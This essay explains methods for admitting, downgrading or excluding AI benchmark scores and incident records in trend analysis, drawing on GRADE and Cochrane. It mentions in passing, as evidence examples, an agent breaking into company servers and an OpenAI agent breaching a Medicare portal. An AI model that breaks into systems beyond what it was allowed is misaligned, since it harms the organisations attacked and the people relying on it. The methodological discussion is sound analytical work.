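Few benchmark scores or incident reports satisfy every rule for good trend data. A score may come from a sound, well-documented test that only the developer has run, and an incident may be thoroughly investigated but have no known exposure (how much the system was used). An analyst needs a way to combine separate judgments like these into one decision to admit the record at full strength, downgrade it by giving it less weight or stating less confidence in the result, or exclude it.

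### Pass or fail, points or grades

The simplest design admits a record only if it passes every rule. This is easy to apply and prevents analysts from inventing reasons to drop results they dislike. But a strict rule on test protocols would by itself exclude nearly all the published benchmark results in *Evaluation Cards*, because they lack a setting needed to rerun the test. A pass-or-fail design also treats a missing temperature setting as seriously as a leaked answer key.

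A points total gives partial credit instead, as *BetterBench* does for benchmarks. But points earned on some rules can offset a fault that they do nothing to fix. Suppose there are eight rules worth ten points each. One benchmark result gets full marks on seven rules and zero for contamination, because the model had memorised the test, for a total of 70 out of 80. Another result gets eight points on every rule, for a total of 64. The memorised result ranks higher, although it is nearly worthless as evidence of ability. Giving contamination more points solves this only if the other rules combined can't outweigh the penalty, which makes contamination a pass-or-fail rule.

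A total score also doesn't account for what the record is being used to show. A record without exposure data can't establish how often agents cause harm, but the gap doesn't matter if the claim is only that an agent once did.

Medical researchers faced the same choice when they combined the results of clinical trials. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, states in an older edition of its handbook that scales with a summary score are "emphatically discouraged". It asks reviewers to judge each possible source of bias separately and justify each judgement. According to Cochrane's *Summary assessments of the risk of bias*, reviewers then decide which sources matter most for their review. For example, if assessors know who received the new drug, that matters a great deal when they are judging patients' pain but hardly at all when they are recording deaths.

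### GRADE as a model

GRADE is the best-known system for grading medical evidence with stated reasons. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, explain the full method, though a newer online book is gradually replacing their text. Reviewers rate all the evidence on one outcome, such as whether a drug shortens hospital stays, as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high. Observational studies start at low. Reviewers can then take off one or two levels for each of five faults. The AI examples in this table are a synthesis and not part of GRADE:

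| Reason to rate down | Medical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Assessors know who got the drug | A developer grades its own model |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody can explain why | Two testers get very different scores for one model |
| Indirectness | A trial measures bone density instead of fractures | A coding score stands in for paid work |
| Imprecision | The interval includes both benefit and harm | The interval includes doubling times of four and seven months |
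| Publication bias | Failed trials stay unpublished | A company reports only its best benchmarks |

Evidence about AI capabilities can be very indirect. A METR researcher says in the January note that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually than for software tasks. A four-hour software horizon is therefore very weak evidence that a model can do four hours of ordinary office work on a screen.

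Reviewers can also raise a rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

Schünemann and colleagues insist that GRADE is "not a quantitative system", even though reviewers add and subtract levels. In their example, where there are slight doubts about three of the five faults, one reviewer might reasonably leave the evidence at high and another might lower it to moderate, but both should explain why. Freedom from the other faults also doesn't make up for a serious one. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* adds that when a decision depends on several critical outcomes, the overall rating is usually the lowest among them, so strong evidence on one outcome can't make up for weak evidence on another.

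The rating also depends on the exact claim. Under *Core GRADE 2* (2025), part of a simplified version of the system, reviewers choose a threshold, such as the smallest benefit that patients would consider important, and downgrade the evidence for imprecision if the confidence interval crosses it. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had an interval of 107 to 161 days. The claim that horizons doubled in under seven months needs no downgrade for imprecision, because the whole interval is below that threshold, but the claim that they doubled in under five months (about 152 days) would need one, because the interval crosses it.

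Even the starting level can depend on the question. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, of whom 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel. The study had no comparison group, which would normally make it very weak evidence. But people who haven't had the procedure hardly ever get a perforated bowel in any given 30 days, so for this purpose the study is as good as a rigorous trial. Existence claims about AI often have the same advantage. One well-logged case of an agent breaking into a company's servers is enough to show that this can happen, because an agent wouldn't do it by coincidence. A claim that AI has increased losses from investment fraud does need a comparison, because people were losing money to this kind of fraud long before scammers had AI.

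GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence from the decision about what to do. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) generally advise making strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, but they allow exceptions. A company with weak evidence that its new model is dangerous might sensibly delay the release, even though the same evidence is too weak to include in a trend line.

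The main objection to grading is that it leaves room for motivated reasoning because it relies on discretion. Grades may also be inconsistent. Bean and colleagues' reviewers, for example, agreed only moderately about the same benchmark papers. Schünemann and colleagues, who defend GRADE, say its great merit is that it makes reviewers' judgements explicit, not that it makes them reproducible. Analysts of AI data could reduce both problems by writing their grading criteria before seeing the scores and having two people grade each record separately.

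In incident research, Mengesha and colleagues already use confidence labels, citing GRADE as a precedent. Their lowest tier is abstention, which they treat as a finding because it identifies where data are missing. GRADE has no equivalent. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's health research council (NHMRC), says that a rating can't fall below "very low" however many faults the evidence has.

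### The case for weighting

Excluding a flawed record discards whatever information it contains. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an outside tester scores a model at 60% and its developer scores it at 66%. Chance gives each score a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 points). Developers' choices also push their scores up or down by varying amounts, which adds a bias variance of 16 to the developer's score, for a total of 20.

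The standard method weights each score by one divided by its variance. The weights are 1/4 and 1/20, or 5 to 1.

| Method | Estimate | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside score only | 60% | 4 |
| Plain average | 63% | 6 |
| Weighted 5 to 1 | 61% | 3.3 |

Weighting the scores gives the most precise estimate, although excluding the developer's score is nearly as good. A plain average is worse than either. Self-reported scores are much more valuable for models that no outsider has tested, because there is otherwise no data.

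Several scores from one company may share the same bias, so analysts should not weight them as if they were independent. For example, each company score might have a variance of 20, with 16 from shared bias and 4 from luck, while an outside score has a variance of 4. If an analyst weights each score by the inverse of its variance, ten company scores will together outweigh the outside score by 2 to 1. But averaging the ten scores reduces only the variance from luck, to 0.4, and leaves the 16 from bias. The outside score should outweigh all ten together by about 4 to 1.

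### What weighting cannot repair

The 5-to-1 calculation assumes that developers' biases average out to zero. If self-reported scores tend to be too high, weighting reduces the error but does not remove it, and a change in the mix of sources can then look like progress in capabilities.

Suppose self-reported scores are 3 points too high, and their share of the data rises from 20% one year to 80% the next, while the models don't improve.

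| | Year 1 | Year 2 | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported share of scores | 20% | 80% | |
| Error in the plain average | 0.6 points | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Error with 5-to-1 weights | 0.1 points | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |

Weighting removes only about a third of the false gain. Excluding the self-reported scores would remove all of it, as would plotting self-reported and outside scores as separate series, since neither series would show progress. An analyst could also subtract the 3 points, but would have to know that the gap was 3 points in both years.

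Weighting can't recover missing results either. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 trials of antidepressants registered with the US drug regulator, which considered 38 of them positive. Researchers published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in print and 11 appeared as positive. A reader of the published trials would have found 48 of 51 positive, or 94%, while the regulator's count was 38 of 74, or 51%. Weighting the 51 published trials differently could not restore the other 23. Benchmark results that a company decides not to publish create the same problem.

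The bias variance is also hard to estimate. Guyatt and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. They note that reviewers disagree even about how many faults make a study high-risk. One team they cite required a single fault, another two and another three.

### Choosing between weighting and exclusion

Under Guyatt and colleagues' rule, reviewers choose between the two approaches case by case. They sort studies into low and high risk of bias and check how much weight the low-risk studies carry in the combined estimate. If the low-risk studies carry very little weight, reviewers use all the studies but usually lower the certainty rating. If they carry at least 35% to 45%, reviewers compare the two groups' results. They use only the low-risk studies if the results differ, and all the studies if the results agree, since bias apparently hasn't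 distorted the high-risk ones.

In trials of steroids for pneumonia, for example, the studies at low risk of bias found that treatment shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, while those at high risk found 4.4 days. The low-risk studies carried 69% of the weight, so the reviewers relied on them alone.

If this rule were applied to AI, the treatment of scores would depend on the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, developers' scores roughly matched Epoch AI's, so an analyst could reasonably use both. Donahue found a larger average gap between developers' scores and independent ones, so an analyst combining scores from many benchmarks should keep the two kinds separate.

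The direction of the bias also matters. Companies have an incentive to make their new models look good, so when a company reports that its new model did worse than the old one, self-reporting is a poor reason to doubt the result.

### What strict rules cost

Strict rules leave fewer records, and often older ones, because outside testing takes time. In the earlier invented example, 12 models released over two years gave a slope with a standard error of 0.29 doublings a year. If an analyst admits only models that outsiders have tested, and this leaves six models from the first 18 months, the standard error rises to 0.55.

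Exclusion rules can also remove some kinds of system more than others. In Costa's sample, all 35 open-weight systems have an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed systems don't, including every closed system from 2026. Requiring an estimate would therefore keep all the open-weight systems and remove the newest closed ones. If closed systems are still the strongest, progress would seem to stall in 2026 because companies had stopped disclosing compute. Requiring peer review would remove a larger share of records, leaving six of the 71 quantitative results in the audit.

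The best safeguard is to run the analysis with and without the disputed records. Cochrane's *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies* encourages reviewers who restrict their main analysis to test how the conclusions would change if they included the other studies. This check is common but far from universal. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* found that only 28 review groups (56%) had specific advice on how to use quality ratings in the analysis. If a trend in AI capabilities stays the same with and without self-reported scores, whether to admit them matters little. If the trend changes, the analyst should publish both versions.

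### Costa's minimum record for a forecast

Costa's five audit questions test whether existing evidence can support a forecast. He also sets out a minimum record that a forecaster should publish with any dated forecast:

1. the exact quantity to be forecast, and the population of systems or tasks it covers;
2. the benchmark, its version, the history of its questions and the link between versions;
3. the exact model, harness, tools, grader and computing budget;
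4. the systems with data on both the supposed cause and the outcome, and an account of why other data are missing;
5. the sources, how much they depend on each other, and any independent replications;
6. a plan, fixed in advance, for testing the forecasting method on past data, including after changes in measurement.

The first five items answer his five questions, in a slightly different order. The sixth adds a backtest, in which the forecaster makes a forecast using only the data available at some earlier date, then compares it with what happened. If the method's 80% intervals contain the true result only half the time, they are too narrow.

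Costa thinks forecasters can use imperfect measurements. In his view, a forecast based on release dates can be useful even if compute figures are missing, and an agent benchmark can be informative even if it changes. He considers it a mistake to hide such choices and then present a narrow interval as if it accounted for them, and he wants forecasters to show where the extrapolation begins.

This is a sensible standard for forecasts, because readers who know about the gaps can widen the uncertainty themselves. Disclosure helps less when a measurement is faulty. If a model memorised the answers to a test, a footnote saying so doesn't make its score evidence of ability. Compiling the full record would also take a lot of work. Costa's supporting files contain 26 data tables, more than most people will produce for a single chart.

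### A short rule set

The following rules are a synthesis and not an established standard. Every claim needs a record that meets four conditions:

- The analyst has stated the claim, including the ability or harm, the systems and the period.
- The record identifies the system and the date as precisely as the claim requires.
- Other people can trace the record to its original source.
- The record has no known fault that could have produced the claimed result by itself.

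If a record fails any of these, the analyst should exclude it for that claim. Further conditions depend on what kind of claim it is:

| Claim | What else the record needs |
|---|---|
| A system did something by a certain date | Evidence that the system, and not a person, did the decisive part |
| A system performs at a certain level | Sound questions, a recorded protocol, and a named human baseline for any comparison with people |
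| An ability improved at a certain rate | Enough systems, fixed conditions or linked scores, and the same kind of date and tester throughout |
| A harm became more or less frequent | One case definition, an estimate of exposure, and stable or corrected reporting |

If a record does not meet one of these further conditions, the analyst should first see whether it supports a narrower claim. If the original claim is still worth making, the analyst can downgrade the record and give the reason in a sentence. Excluded records should stay on a public list with the reasons, so that anyone who disagrees can put them back.

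Here is how the rules apply to six records:

| Record | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours | A model had passed 16 hours on METR's tasks by spring 2026 | Its horizon was 16 hours, or any other exact value | Admit as a lower bound |
| Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | With OpenAI's memory features, Astra could solve nearly all of these games by September 2026 | Astra improved by 92 points on Sol, which ran in the Standard harness | Admit for the existence claim; exclude from the Standard series |
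| OpenAI's own 95.0% for Astra on ARC-AGI-2 | Astra can solve most of these puzzles | Astra is 2.5 points better than Sol, which ARC Prize tested | Downgrade, and plot separately from outside scores |
| Anthropic's index of research led by Claude, from under 1% to 26% | Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew between February and August 2026 | Its role grew at a precisely known rate | Downgrade until outsiders re-rate a sample |
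| The Medicare breach | An OpenAI agent could break into a working government portal by June 2026 | Such breaches are becoming more common | Admit for the existence claim |
| A yearly count from an incident database | The database recorded that many events under its own definition | AI became more dangerous per use | Admit as a count; exclude as a risk rate without exposure data |

Requiring records to pass every rule would probably exclude all six, including some good evidence that AI agents can do things that matter. Scoring records by total points might admit Astra's 99.9% to the wrong series, because the test is well documented and an outside organisation ran it.

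Anthropic's index is the most borderline case. The company's own model made the ratings, which is a serious risk of bias, but the reported rise is at least 26-fold. Under GRADE, reviewers can raise the rating of an observational study when the effect is that large, because bias is less likely to explain all of it. The index wouldn't qualify, however, because this applies only to otherwise rigorous studies. The size of the rise is still a good reason to believe that Claude's role grew, but it doesn't make the 26% figure more accurate.
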